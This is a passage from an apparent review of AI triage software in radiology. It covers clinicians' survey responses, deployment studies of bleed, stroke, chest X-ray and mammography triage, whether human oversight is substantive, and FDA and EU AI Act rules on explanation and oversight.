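The fourth row shows the researchers' main planned comparison, the only one in which the two groups differed by more than chance would easily explain. Neuroradiologists probably gain less from the software because they miss fewer bleeds, so a false alarm is more likely to just waste their time.

The 3.1% may be quite reasonable, though it looks like extreme under-reliance. In the earlier example, when the software flagged a scan on which the radiologist saw no blood, it was right only about 1 time in 100, or 1 in 20 where bleeds were common. If the radiologist sees a bleed that the software doesn't flag, trusting the software would mean ignoring visible blood. Distrust does harm mainly when the radiologist refuses to look again, which the survey didn't cover. In Ketabi and colleagues' survey, only three of 46 participants said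 they would dismiss a contradictory result outright. Sixteen residents and ten senior radiologists said they would examine the model's explanation, and many of the seniors would also consult colleagues or the literature.

The radiologists' written comments were mostly about errors. Twenty-two mentioned false alarms, often caused by calcium in the fold between the two halves of the brain, streaks on the image or patient movement. Seven said results came late or were missing when they dictated the report. One wrote "Please remove AI completely", and another called the tool "great". The radiologists asked for more precise localisation, fewer false alarms, better timing, and more feedback or training.

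Their complaints suggest that false flags can take too much time to check even when the AI marks the image. These radiologists had an overlay, yet only 10.8% said that the AI shortened their reading time. They asked for a more precise mark, which might have helped, but even quick checks add up when most flags are false. Del Gaizo and colleagues suggest that showing the software's confidence might also help with disputed flags.

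A late result can also cause legal worries. A flag that appears after the radiologist has signed the report leaves a record that the software's result conflicted with theirs, and one radiologist feared it could "frame" them. About a third felt legally vulnerable when overriding the AI. An explanation that arrives on time would at least let the radiologist record why they disagreed.

### General practitioners and daily users

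A public clinic in Singapore gives AI triage results to doctors who are not radiologists. Since January 2025, software called Lunit INSIGHT CXR has labelled every chest X-ray normal or abnormal and displayed a heat map with a table of suspected findings. Doctors can act on a normal result immediately, and a radiologist reports on the X-ray by the next day. X-rays labelled abnormal get a radiologist's report the same day. Kuang, Fong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 of the clinic's doctors for *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage*.

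The doctors liked the heat map when it marked a single abnormality, because it drew their attention to the right place. One found it confusing when it marked many, saying "the whole heat map lights up then I'm scratching my head". The doctors also wanted a comparison with earlier X-rays. The software highlighted a patient's pneumonia as abnormal even when it was clearing up, which didn't help a doctor who wanted to know whether the treatment was working. And they couldn't discuss the patient with the software as they could with a radiologist.

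They thought it flagged too much, and the clinic's figures support them. The clinic had lowered the cut-off so that the software would miss less, which gave it a sensitivity of 93.2% and a specificity of 71.7% in local tests. In ten weeks, it labelled 410 of 587 X-rays (70%) abnormal. At those rates, about 64% of the X-rays would have had to be abnormal:

0.932 × 0.64 + 0.283 × 0.36 ≈ 0.70

That seems high for general practice, so the software may have raised even more false alarms than the tests predicted, unless the count includes many minor findings.

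Doctors who were confident in reading X-rays found the tool most useful, because they were ready to act before the radiologist reported. Less confident doctors preferred to wait for the report, even with a heat map. This fits the idea that marking an area of an image helps only those who can judge what the area shows. Doctors who can't were helped most by the radiologist, whom the participants described as a safety net and someone to share legal responsibility.

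Experienced radiologists made more detailed requests. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026), in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 11 radiologists in Thailand who had used AI on chest X-rays for four years, and 10 AI experts. The radiologists said they read the X-ray and form a preliminary diagnosis before looking at the AI's result, then recheck the image wherever the two differ. They wanted a heat map they could switch on and off, a confidence level for each finding, and a list of what the software is good and bad at. They had learned its recurring errors, such as mistaking nipple shadows or heart-monitor leads for disease, and wanted a quick way to report them.

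They didn't agree on everything. One wanted each coloured region labelled with its finding, while another was annoyed by software that produced a separate heat map for every tiny abnormality. A single overlay with labels might satisfy both. The AI experts wanted details of the training data more than the radiologists did. One of them warned that a high confidence score doesn't guarantee that the heat map is in the right place. A radiologist looking at the two together could easily assume that it does.

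### How experience changes the requests

Both groups want to know where the software sees a problem and how often it is wrong. Users are more specific about when and how they want to see this information. In the King's survey, 50% preferred AI as a first reader that highlights abnormalities for the radiologist, and 38% preferred it as a second reader. Many of the Thai radiologists wanted to look at the image first and reveal the AI's marks afterwards, similar to what the Royal College of Radiologists recommends for trainees.

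Enthusiasm also seems to fall with use, from the 71% who preferred AI triage in the King's survey to the 29% who would recommend keeping CINA. But these surveys covered different software, scans and countries, and the Thai and Singaporean users were much more positive than the American ones. Togher, Dean and colleagues (2024) made a fairer comparison in *Evolution of radiology staff perspectives during artificial intelligence (AI) implementation*, surveying one department's radiology staff before it introduced software that flags possible lung cancer on chest X-rays, and again one month and seven months afterwards. The staff mostly expected the software to save time at first, but later they mostly valued faster follow-up for patients.

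Specialty affects preferences too. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, surgeons tried several kinds of explanation for software that recognises anatomy during operations, and gave saliency maps the lowest average satisfaction score. The maps highlighted the most obvious structures, but the surgeons cared more about the areas between them, where a cut is most dangerous. A map of the most suspicious spot is more useful to a radiologist looking for a bleed.

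### How far to believe a survey

Surveys are good at revealing problems that experiments miss. If every AI result in a reader study appears on time, the study can't show that results often arrive after the radiologist has finished the report. Surveys can also show whether clinicians will accept a tool at all, which matters because an explanation is useless if the radiologist has switched the software off.

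The percentages are less reliable, because people with strong opinions are more likely to reply. If 40 of a practice's 200 radiologists dislike the software, and all 40 reply but only one in five of the others does, then 56% of the 72 respondents will dislike it, although the true figure is 20%. Del Gaizo and colleagues report 65 responses but not how many radiologists they invited. Between 15% and 27% of staff replied to each of Togher and colleagues' surveys. Del Gaizo and colleagues also counted neutral answers as not agreeing, so some of those outside the 3.1% who trusted the AI in a conflict may have been neutral rather than distrustful.

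Clinicians may also misjudge or conceal their own behaviour. Only 6.2% of the teleradiologists said they examined a scan less thoroughly when the AI marked it negative. Few radiologists would want to admit this, even anonymously. But in the eye-tracking experiment on mammograms, readers looked less at cancers the AI had missed.

Self-assessment is an especially weak measure of understanding. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) examined 82 studies in which people tried out explanations from real AI models. Thirty-three of the studies assessed understanding, and 17 of these relied only on participants' own reports. Only two used questionnaires to find out how participants thought the model worked, and a third asked open questions about it. Most research teams wrote their own questionnaires and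 almost none reused earlier questions, so scores can't be compared across studies. Samples were also often small, with 16 participants or fewer in 21 of the 41 purely quantitative studies.

Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues distinguish understanding an explanation from understanding the model. A radiologist may correctly read a heat map as "the software reacted to this area" without knowing that the software confuses calcium with blood. In one of the studies they reviewed, experts found the display easy to interpret but didn't learn from it how the model worked. A better test would show radiologists 20 past flags with their explanations, then ask which of 20 new scans the software would wrongly flag. Those who had learned that it confuses calcium with blood should do better than chance, regardless of how well they said they understood it.

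A survey also can't establish that the explanation clinicians prefer leads to better decisions. In the chest X-ray experiment with boxes and typical examples, doctors were more accurate with the boxes when the AI was right, but they didn't rate the boxes as significantly more useful. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* compared three kinds of explanation for software that assesses how far a cancer has spread. The one that radiologists trusted most followed clinical reasoning but took more mental effort. A simpler one gave only basic trust but let them catch errors by checking individual lesions, which is closer to what a radiologist needs when a flag is disputed.

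The King's team now plans to test its brain MRI software, MIDI, in practice. Tundra Space's *Triage Radiology Imaging Assessment for Greater Effectiveness (TRIAGE)* lists a randomised trial with a planned enrolment of 100,800. The trial is due to start in March 2027 and will measure how quickly radiologists report the scans and how useful doctors find the tool. If some hospitals in such a trial showed the heat map and others only the flag, the results could also help determine whether the 60% whose confidence rose had good reason to be more confident.

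## What deployed triage shows about the human in the loop

Studies of hospitals that already use triage software can show whether reports arrive sooner and whether patients benefit, while surveys record what clinicians think of the software. Both outcomes depend heavily on who receives the recommendation. A radiologist who will read the scan anyway can compare the software's result with a full reading, while an emergency doctor working overnight may have only the flag and a limited ability to read a head CT.

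### The radiologist who reads every scan

A radiologist at a workstation has the full scan, older scans and the doctor's request, so they are in the best position to check a flag, but the software also has little to add. In *Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage*, Savage, Tanwar and colleagues (2024) followed one American radiology department through two periods in 2021. Radiologists first read head CTs without AI, then with a pop-up from Aidoc's software that alerted them to suspected bleeds. The study covered 9,954 scans, about a fifth of which showed a bleed.

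| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeds detected | 98.6% | 98.9% |
| Scans without a bleed correctly cleared | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Average time to report a bleed | 147.1 minutes | 149.9 minutes |

Only the difference in the second row was statistically significant, and on that measure the radiologists did worse with the AI. That difference amounts to about 24 extra false reports of bleeding among the 4,870 scans without a bleed in the second period. Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times* notes that the radiologists may have been too good to improve much. They missed only 1.4% of bleeds without the AI. The two periods fell in different months, so a busier autumn could have hidden a small gain in speed.

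Bark, Basu and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical Impact of an AI Decision Support System*, looked at what happened to patients after triage. At a Swedish university hospital, HealthICH+ software checked the head CTs of 2,306 patients and flagged 288 of them in the worklist. Of the 278 flags with complete records, 82% were correct. Radiologists reported 140 of these scans faster than the median unflagged scan of the same urgency. The gain was 30 minutes or more for only 17 patients, all with routine scans. None of the 17 needed the on-call neurosurgeon, a higher level of care or emergency surgery as a result. Ten had bleeds or other problems that their doctors already knew about, and three had been flagged incorrectly.

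Even the figure of 140 probably overstates the benefit. If flagging made no difference, about half of the 278 flagged scans would still be faster than the median, and 140 is almost exactly half.

AI triage could save little time on urgent scans because the referring doctors had already marked them as urgent, and radiologists typically reported them within about half an hour whether or not the AI flagged them. Neurosurgeons often looked at the most urgent scans without waiting for a radiologist.

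AI triage has saved much more time in long queues than in short ones. *Advanced machine learning in action* describes an early American deployment in which software checked 347 routine head CTs and moved 94 of them up the list, 60 of which showed a bleed. Radiologists read the promoted scans after a median of 19 minutes, compared with 512 minutes for those left as routine. Five of the patients were outpatients with newly discovered bleeds. According to the *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence for Abnormality Detection in High-volume Neuroimaging*, the radiologists didn't know that the software had changed the order, so the gain required neither an explanation nor a visible flag. At another hospital in the same review, where radiologists could see the flags, the average wait for flagged outpatient scans fell from 674 to 70 minutes, but waits for emergency scans did not clearly fall.

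One study does report that patients did better. Healio's *Use of AI software led to improved outcomes* (2023) describes how Kotovich and colleagues compared patients with brain bleeds who came to a trauma centre before it introduced AI with those who came after, 587 in total. The two groups came two years apart, so other improvements in care could explain the difference.

A randomised trial avoids this problem. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) analysed 93,326 chest X-rays that family doctors had requested from five English hospital trusts. On randomly chosen days, the software moved suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue. The median time to a report fell from 47 to 34.1 hours. But patients waited a median of 53 days for a CT scan either way, and the median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days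 with prioritisation and 46 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The hospitals had too few free scanner slots and appointments to act on the earlier reports any sooner. Woznitza and colleagues advise against using AI to reorder these queues.

People can also credit sorting with a gain that has another cause. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, the average time to report a chest X-ray fell from 876 to 82 minutes when software both sorted the list and drafted the reports. The time for normal X-rays fell by 89%, nearly as much as for critical ones. Reordering can't speed up both groups that much, because moving one patient forward moves another back, so most of the gain must have come from the drafts or other changes in the work.

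### Marks that radiologists did not use

Software in Moscow gives radiologists a flag and a copy of the scan with the suspected bleed marked, usually within six minutes. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues, 2025) compared three such products working alone with radiologists who could open the AI's results while writing their reports. The study used 3,409 head CTs from 67 hospitals, and 1,101 of the scans showed a bleed.

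| | AI alone | Radiologists with AI available |
|---|---|---|
| Missed bleeds | 45 | 12 |
| False alarms | 293 | 4 |

The software had found all 12 bleeds that the radiologists missed. Most were small, and some lay in places where surgery or bone made them hard to see. A mark should help most with bleeds like these, but looking at the AI's results was optional. Khoruzhaya and colleagues say the radiologists did not use the results and that the reason is unknown.

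The radiologists also found every bleed that the software missed. This perfect record is a little suspicious, because the experts who decided which scans showed a bleed could see the radiologist's report and the AI's result. They would have been most likely to overlook a bleed that neither mentioned. Since no radiologists worked without AI, the study can't show how many bleeds the software helped them find.

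In deployment, the software flagged 305 scans that the radiologists reported as free of bleeding, the kind of disputed flag discussed in earlier sections. Of these flags, 12 were correct, or about 1 in 25. If a radiologist needed two minutes to search each disputed scan again, all 305 would take about ten hours, or 51 minutes for each extra bleed found. If a mark on the image cut each check to 20 seconds, the total would be about 1 hour 40 minutes, or 8.5 minutes per bleed. Many hospitals would accept 8.5 minutes per extra bleed but not 51.

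Khoruzhaya and colleagues suggest that radiologists could check these flags at the end of a shift, so that false alarms don't interrupt other work. That makes sense for catching small bleeds that would otherwise go unnoticed, but a patient with a growing bleed might wait for hours.

The English chest X-ray trial found a similar gap between what the software marked and what clinicians reported. Clinicians in both groups could see the marked regions and the names of the findings (Stavropoulou, Scarbrough and colleagues, 2026, *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*). Even so, 53 of the 558 patients with lung cancer had an X-ray that the AI classified as abnormal but the clinician reported as normal. Their diagnosis took a median of 106 days, compared with 38 days when both the AI and the clinician judged the X-ray abnormal. In some of these 53 patients, the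 AI may have marked something other than the cancer.

The clinicians had some reason not to trust the marks. They and the AI disagreed on 30% of the X-rays, and when experts reviewed 26,505 of these disagreements, 81% needed no action. One radiologist complained to Stavropoulou and colleagues that the tool was "just saying there's a blob there", without considering the patient's age, symptoms or history. An unexplained false flag takes a radiologist a few minutes at most, but after thousands of them it can be reasonable to stop checking the flags, which means missing the occasional cancer among them.

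### The specialist woken by an alert

An alert to a stroke specialist can save more time than a flag in a radiologist's worklist, because the specialist would not have opened the scan yet. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* reports that with software that detects blocked brain arteries, the stroke team heard about the patient 22 minutes sooner than under standard care, and doctors punctured an artery to reach the clot 23 minutes sooner. The ContaCT summary estimates that saving 23 minutes gives the average patient about 97 more days of healthy life. Earlier studies in *How does artificial intelligence in radiology improve efficiency and health outcomes?* found that the time from scan to treatment fell from 281 to 243 minutes.

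The software may not account for all of the improvement, because a hospital that introduces alerts may reorganise its stroke team at the same time. But the software plausibly helps, because the alert goes straight to someone who can treat the patient.

The phone preview lets the specialist check quickly whether the artery looks blocked, so a false alert takes little time to dismiss. Suppose a hospital scans 1,000 patients a year and a tenth of them have a blockage. With the sensitivity and specificity from ContaCT's test, the specialist would get 88 correct alerts and 94 false ones, or nearly two false alerts a week, some of them at night. At two minutes each, the false alerts would take about three hours a year. The bigger risk is that the specialist gets tired of them and goes back to waiting for the radiologist's call, which would lose the 22 minutes gained.

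A message such as "left middle cerebral artery" would take a second or two to read and tell the specialist where to look first. It would probably be worth including, though these studies measured only the alerts' overall effect. It would not help with the 12 blockages a year that the software missed. The radiologist still has to phone about those patients, and a specialist who has come to expect an alert for every stroke may be slower to respond.

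### The frontline clinician before the report

*Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* covered 375 emergency patients. The AI's result took an average of 12 minutes, and the radiologist's took 71. For about an hour in between, an emergency doctor has only the AI's result and their own assessment of the patient and the scan.

The best evidence on how well such doctors use AI comes from the qER experiment on 150 head CTs described earlier, which was a reader study rather than a deployment. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted reader evaluation in acute CT head interpretation (AI-REACT)*, Novak, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that sensitivity rose by 6.9 points when readers saw the slices the software had marked, while specificity fell by 5.5. Half of the 30 National Health Service readers were emergency clinicians. Their sensitivity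 rose from 81% to 88%, about the same as the radiologists achieved unaided. Average reading time fell from 192 to 173 seconds, although practice may have helped, since everyone read the scans without AI first.

These figures suggest that readers became more willing to call a scan abnormal without becoming much better at telling abnormal scans from normal ones. Sensitivity and specificity added up to 167.3 points without AI and 168.6 with it. The study's main measure, which combines readers' performance across all thresholds for calling a scan abnormal, did not change significantly. Novak and colleagues think the marks prompted readers to look again at places they might have missed, but that they could not dismiss enough of the false ones.

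This result counts against the idea that a mark makes a flag easy to check. If the readers could have checked the marks reliably, they would have found more abnormalities without raising so many false alarms. However, the study had no arm without the marks, so the marks may not have caused this result.

The readers also had less information than they would at work, because they saw the text of the scan request but could not examine the patient. A doctor who knows that a patient is alert and has no headache may find it easier to dismiss a doubtful mark on the scan.

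A false mark can lead to a needless transfer or change of treatment, but a missed abnormality can be worse. qER detected only 58% of bleeds within the brain tissue and 65% of those in the brain's fluid-filled spaces, and readers were no better at finding either kind with its help. The software may still have flagged some of these scans for another reason. But when it finds nothing, it reports only that it found no target abnormality. If the doctor treats that as clearance to send the patient home, the radiologist's report may come too late.

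There is little evidence from frontline use. *Artificial Intelligence-based automated CT brain interpretation to accelerate treatment for acute stroke* compared stroke patients in rural India before and after the introduction of the AI tool qER. One of 72 patients received a clot-dissolving drug before and five of 102 did afterwards, too few to support a firm conclusion. The researchers also excluded 27% of the earlier patients and 45% of the later ones, mostly because the records showed no significant treatment, so the two groups may not be comparable.

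The less confident doctors in the Singapore clinic preferred to wait for the radiologist even when they had a heat map. They were probably right to be careful, but waiting loses most of the time the software was supposed to save.

### The reader who never sees the scan

Radiologists in the MASAI breast screening trial still looked at every mammogram, including those the AI gave low scores. The results are therefore good evidence for using AI to rank mammograms, but not for leaving the low-ranked ones unread.

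The Norwegian proposal to have the AI read first would leave most examinations unread by a radiologist. According to Yao and Chae, the proposal is based on 30,724 past examinations. Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women, 600 of whom have a cancer that radiologists would find. At the rates in the Norwegian study, 70,000 examinations would go unread, and about 16 of those cancers would be among them, or about one in every 4,300 unread examinations. If a radiologist checked a random 1,000 of the unread examinations as a safeguard, the chance of finding at least one of these cancers would be about 20%.

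No one would have an explanation to check, so these women would learn of the mistake at a later screening or when they felt a lump, and only a programme that tracked such cancers would notice a pattern. A programme could instead have radiologists read the unread examinations with the highest scores, where cancers are most likely to be. That would find more cancers, but not those to which the software gave very low scores.

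Measuring such rare mistakes requires large trials. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that England's new EDITH trial will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns that it won't solve the immediate shortage of radiologists.

Leaving images to AI can also reduce the number of missed findings, if the software misses fewer than people do. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* cites a study in which AI detected 99.1% of abnormal chest X-rays, compared with 72.3% for the original radiology reports. In another, AI detected 98% and radiologists 48%, but the AI cleared only 38% of the normal X-rays. If it were used for triage, most normal X-rays would still go to a radiologist.

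The problem is milder when a low rank only delays the reading. In *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020) simulated the queue at a German university hospital. X-rays that the AI wrongly labelled normal went to the end of the list, so patients with critical findings could wait dangerously long. A hospital can limit this harm by setting a maximum wait for every scan.

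### Is the oversight symbolic?

Many hospitals and regulators rely on a human in the loop to catch the software's mistakes. In *Who's really in the loop?*, a *Lancet* article summarised by Pakenham-Walsh (2026), Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that this arrangement offers "more symbolic reassurance than substantive protection". Clinicians lack the time to question the software properly and often defer to it even when other information contradicts it. Abulibdeh and colleagues also argue that AI can spread existing inequalities on a much larger scale, and that a single reviewer, whom the system treats as neutral, will not notice harm to particular groups of patients.

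The Moscow figures are strong evidence that radiologists, at least, do not defer to the software. The radiologists there rejected all 293 of its false flags, and their own four false alarms were all on scans it had not flagged. In the Swedish study, three preliminary reports wrongly described a bleed on a flagged scan, but a specialist who reviewed them thought each was a reasonable reading of the image. The American department reported slightly more false bleeds with AI than without it, but still cleared 99.3% of the scans that had no bleed.

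These radiologists protected patients by reading the whole scan themselves, as they would have done without the software. Their mistakes in Moscow came from ignoring correct flags rather than following wrong ones. To prevent such mistakes, a hospital needs a rule for handling disputed flags and someone with time to apply it.

The criticism is more convincing when applied to frontline clinicians. The AI-REACT readers had unlimited time and a mark to check, yet still accepted too many false findings. A busy doctor who can't read the scan well is unlikely to do better. A screening programme that leaves low-ranked mammograms unread should not count its radiologists as a safeguard for those scans.

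The argument about inequality is harder to test with these studies, because their accuracy figures are for all patients together. But it is right that one reviewer could not see the inequality. Suppose the software misses 4% of bleeds in one group of patients and 8% in another, and a radiologist sees 50 bleeds a year in each. The software would miss two bleeds in one group and four in the other, a difference nobody could distinguish from chance. Only someone who collects results from many radiologists could find the difference.

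Abulibdeh and colleagues propose treating AI output as one opinion in a clinical discussion, letting communities suspend harmful systems, and shifting liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and use the software. The last proposal fits this evidence best, because hospitals and manufacturers choose the cut-off, decide who receives a flag, and can count the errors. Abulibdeh and colleagues' point about overstretched clinicians may also apply more widely than these studies suggest, because most of the evidence comes from hospitals with radiologists on hand. They are especially concerned about poorer countries, where one clinician may care for very many patients.

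### The comparison that nobody has made

None of these studies isolates the effect of an explanation. To do so, researchers would have to give some clinicians a flag alone and others the same flag with an explanation.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Where an explanation came in |
|---|---|---|
| Savage and colleagues | Reading with and without alerts | Not tested separately |
| Bark and colleagues | Flagged and unflagged scans | Not tested separately |
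| Khoruzhaya and colleagues | AI alone and radiologists with AI | Marks available to all the radiologists |
| Woznitza and colleagues | Reading with and without prioritisation | Marks and labels in both groups |
| Novak and colleagues (reader study) | Reading with and without AI | Marks whenever readers had AI |

The gap is not surprising, since researchers have mostly studied whether triage software is accurate and fast. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that studies of screening and triage concentrate on workflow, time and detection rates. Even basic evidence is often weak. In *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools*, Weissflog, Keller and colleagues (2025) examined 32 studies of commercial software for brain bleeds. Only 22% were prospective, meaning researchers planned the study before collecting the data.

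A better test could follow the English chest X-ray trial, which switched prioritisation on and off by day. A hospital could switch the marks on and off in the same way while leaving the flags on throughout. Researchers could then measure how quickly radiologists phoned the surgeon about a real bleed, how long they spent on false flags, and how many flagged bleeds they missed.

The last of these would require a large trial. If radiologists missed 1.1% of bleeds, as in Moscow, and marks halved that rate, researchers would need about 4,300 bleeds in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If one scan in five showed a bleed, the trial would need about 43,000 scans in total. It would need somewhat more because the marks would change by day rather than by patient. Moscow's AI services processed 226,942 head CTs in 2024 alone.

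## What regulation and clinical setting require

American law limits what triage software can show about a single scan, but requires the manufacturer to describe the software in detail. European law will require transparency and human oversight without prescribing any form of explanation. Neither specifies how much each clinician needs to see, which depends on their skill, the time they have and the other tests they can order.

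### The American rule for triage software

21 CFR 892.2080 (reproduced on FindLaw) defines triage software as a type of medical device. The software analyses images and notifies a chosen list of clinicians when an urgent case is ready for review. It may not mark the image, point clinicians to a particular spot, or remove cases from the reading queue, and every patient still receives ordinary care.

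To add a box or a heat map to a triage flag, a manufacturer needs clearance in another category, such as software for detection and diagnosis. Even a message such as "left middle cerebral artery" might require that clearance, because it could count as directing attention to a location. Naming the suspected condition seems acceptable, since Aidoc's pop-up does so.

The rule requires much more explanation of the tool. The labelling (the instructions and other documents that come with the product) must describe the intended patients, the intended users and their training, and situations in which the software may fail. It must also summarise the manufacturer's tests, including the software's accuracy, the statistical uncertainty, and whether clinicians reviewed urgent images sooner. It must break down the results by factors such as lesion type, disease stage and imaging equipment.

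A radiologist with a flagged head CT could learn from the labelling that the software does worse on small bleeds, but not which slice triggered the flag. Nothing in the rule requires the labelling information to appear beside the flag, so the radiologist may not have read it. The labelling also can't give the share of flags that will be correct at a particular hospital, which the hospital has to work out itself because it depends on how common bleeds are there.

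The rule gives no reason for banning marks, but the aim is probably to limit the software's influence to timing. An unmarked flag mainly affects when a radiologist reads a scan, while a mark can also affect what they find. They might stop searching after finding a marked bleed, or search less carefully when there is no mark. If a product adds no marks, the FDA can judge it mostly by its accuracy and the time it saves, without an experiment on how marks affect readers.

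Without a marked slice, radiologists take much longer to dismiss false flags. A radiologist who has overlooked a faint bleed also lacks the mark that might have revealed it.

This drawback arises mostly after the radiologist has read the scan and disagrees with the flag, whereas marks are most dangerous before the first look. A rule that allowed marks once the radiologist had recorded a first reading would reduce the drawback and keep much of the protection. The FDA would still need evidence that late marks don't lead radiologists to report harmless calcium as blood.

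### Why the FDA refused an exemption

Before selling triage software in the United States, a manufacturer normally submits a 510(k), which compares the product with a similar one already on the market. Harrison.ai, which makes the Harrison.Rad model, petitioned the FDA to exempt some products from this step. The FDA received the petition in October 2025 and rejected it on 1 April 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*.

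Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the petition covered triage software and three types of software for detection or diagnosis. Under the proposal, manufacturers that met certain conditions would have assessed the risks of their own products and decided how to monitor them after sale. Most of the more than 45 public comments opposed it.

The FDA disagreed with the petition's claim that radiologists would readily notice harmful changes in the software by looking at the images. For an individual patient, nobody may know whether the software or the radiologist is right until a misdiagnosis has happened. A doctor may need a biopsy to find out whether a flag on a screening mammogram is correct.

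The mammogram is the FDA's strongest example. A head CT is a weaker one, because a radiologist can often tell whether a bright spot on the scan is blood. But even a radiologist who checks every flag correctly may not notice that the software has started to miss more bleeds. If an update lowered its sensitivity from 95% to 85%, then at a hospital with 20 bleeds among 1,000 scans, the software would miss three bleeds instead of one. Better explanations of the flags wouldn't reveal the problem, because the missed bleeds have no flags.

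The FDA also rejected the idea that a manufacturer with one cleared product can be trusted to test the next. It looked at all the products cleared under one product code over several years and found that it had put every application on hold, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of those manufacturers already had a similar product on the market. This is a good reason to keep the review, since clinicians who rely on the accuracy figures in the labelling cannot check the tests behind them.

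The FDA suggested predetermined change control plans for manufacturers that want to update their software more easily. Under such a plan, the manufacturer gets approval in advance for specific changes it may make.

### When there is no time to review the reasons

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out which software for clinicians is excluded from the legal definition of a medical device. The current version, transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced one issued on 6 January. To be excluded, software must meet four conditions. One is that it doesn't analyse medical images, so image triage software doesn't qualify. Bill Lotter, a researcher quoted in Carey's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, expects the guidance to have little effect on traditional radiology AI.

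Another condition comes close to a definition of an adequate explanation. Clinicians must be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. The FDA recommends giving them:

- the software's purpose, intended users and intended patients
- the information it needs about the patient, and how good that information must be
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested it
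- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected data.

The most useful information should come first, with further detail available on request.

The FDA thinks software for urgent decisions can't meet this condition, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the reasons. It also warns that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. A stroke alert would therefore not meet the condition, however well the manufacturer explained it.

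This makes sense if reviewing the reasons means reading about training data and validation studies. It is less convincing for a marked slice, which a radiologist can check in seconds. But the FDA is deciding which products can go without regulation, so caution is reasonable. For software used in urgent cases, testing before sale has to provide much of the protection that an explanation might offer when there is more time.

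Under the guidance, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements for a program that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary with a suggested diagnosis, as long as a clinician reviews the draft. If the program also analyses the image to produce the findings, the requirements apply.

### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems. These include many AI medical devices, generally those that an outside body must assess before sale. Three of the Act's articles concern explanation.

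Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The system must come with instructions that cover its accuracy, limits and known risks. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) points out that the Act sets no specific level of explainability and requires documentation rather than explanation tools. A manufacturer could probably comply by supplying good instructions, without providing a heat map.

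Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it. A radiologist who reads every flagged scan can do all of this. An emergency doctor who can't read the scan well is free to override the software but may have no good grounds for doing so. Article 14 should therefore require more support for the emergency doctor, though it doesn't specify what kind.

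If a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects someone, Article 86 gives them the right to ask the organisation that used the system to explain its role and the main elements of the decision. In a hospital, that person would be the patient. But the right covers only systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which deals with uses such as recruitment, credit and policing. Medical devices come under Annex I, so most triage software seems to fall outside Article 86.

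There may be an exception, because Annex III also lists systems for triaging emergency patients. A lawyer could argue that this includes software that decides whose scan a radiologist reads first. The phrase more naturally describes software that ranks patients as they arrive at the emergency department, but the question remains open.

The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, also requires organisations to inform people about automated decisions. Abgrall and colleagues note that experts disagree about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. The requirement is likely to help patients less when a clinician makes the final decision.

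In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) delayed Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act by a year for AI medical devices. They will now apply from 2 August 2028, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) notes that the delay is limited to Chapter III of the Act, which doesn't include Article 86. Article 86 therefore formally applied from 2 August 2026, but the right it grants may have little practical effect until 2 December 2027, when the rules that class Annex III systems as high-risk begin to apply.

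A manufacturer that sells the first unit of a triage product before August 2028 can keep selling the product without meeting the new duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must still comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption could discourage improvements. If regulators treated a new explanation feature as a significant change, adding a marked slice in 2029 would bring the whole product under the Act.

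The European Commission may also limit the AI Act's requirements, including Articles 13 and 14, where existing product laws, including those for medical devices, already give equal protection. It must specify where this applies by August 2027. Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) notes that medical devices did not get the exemption that machinery received.

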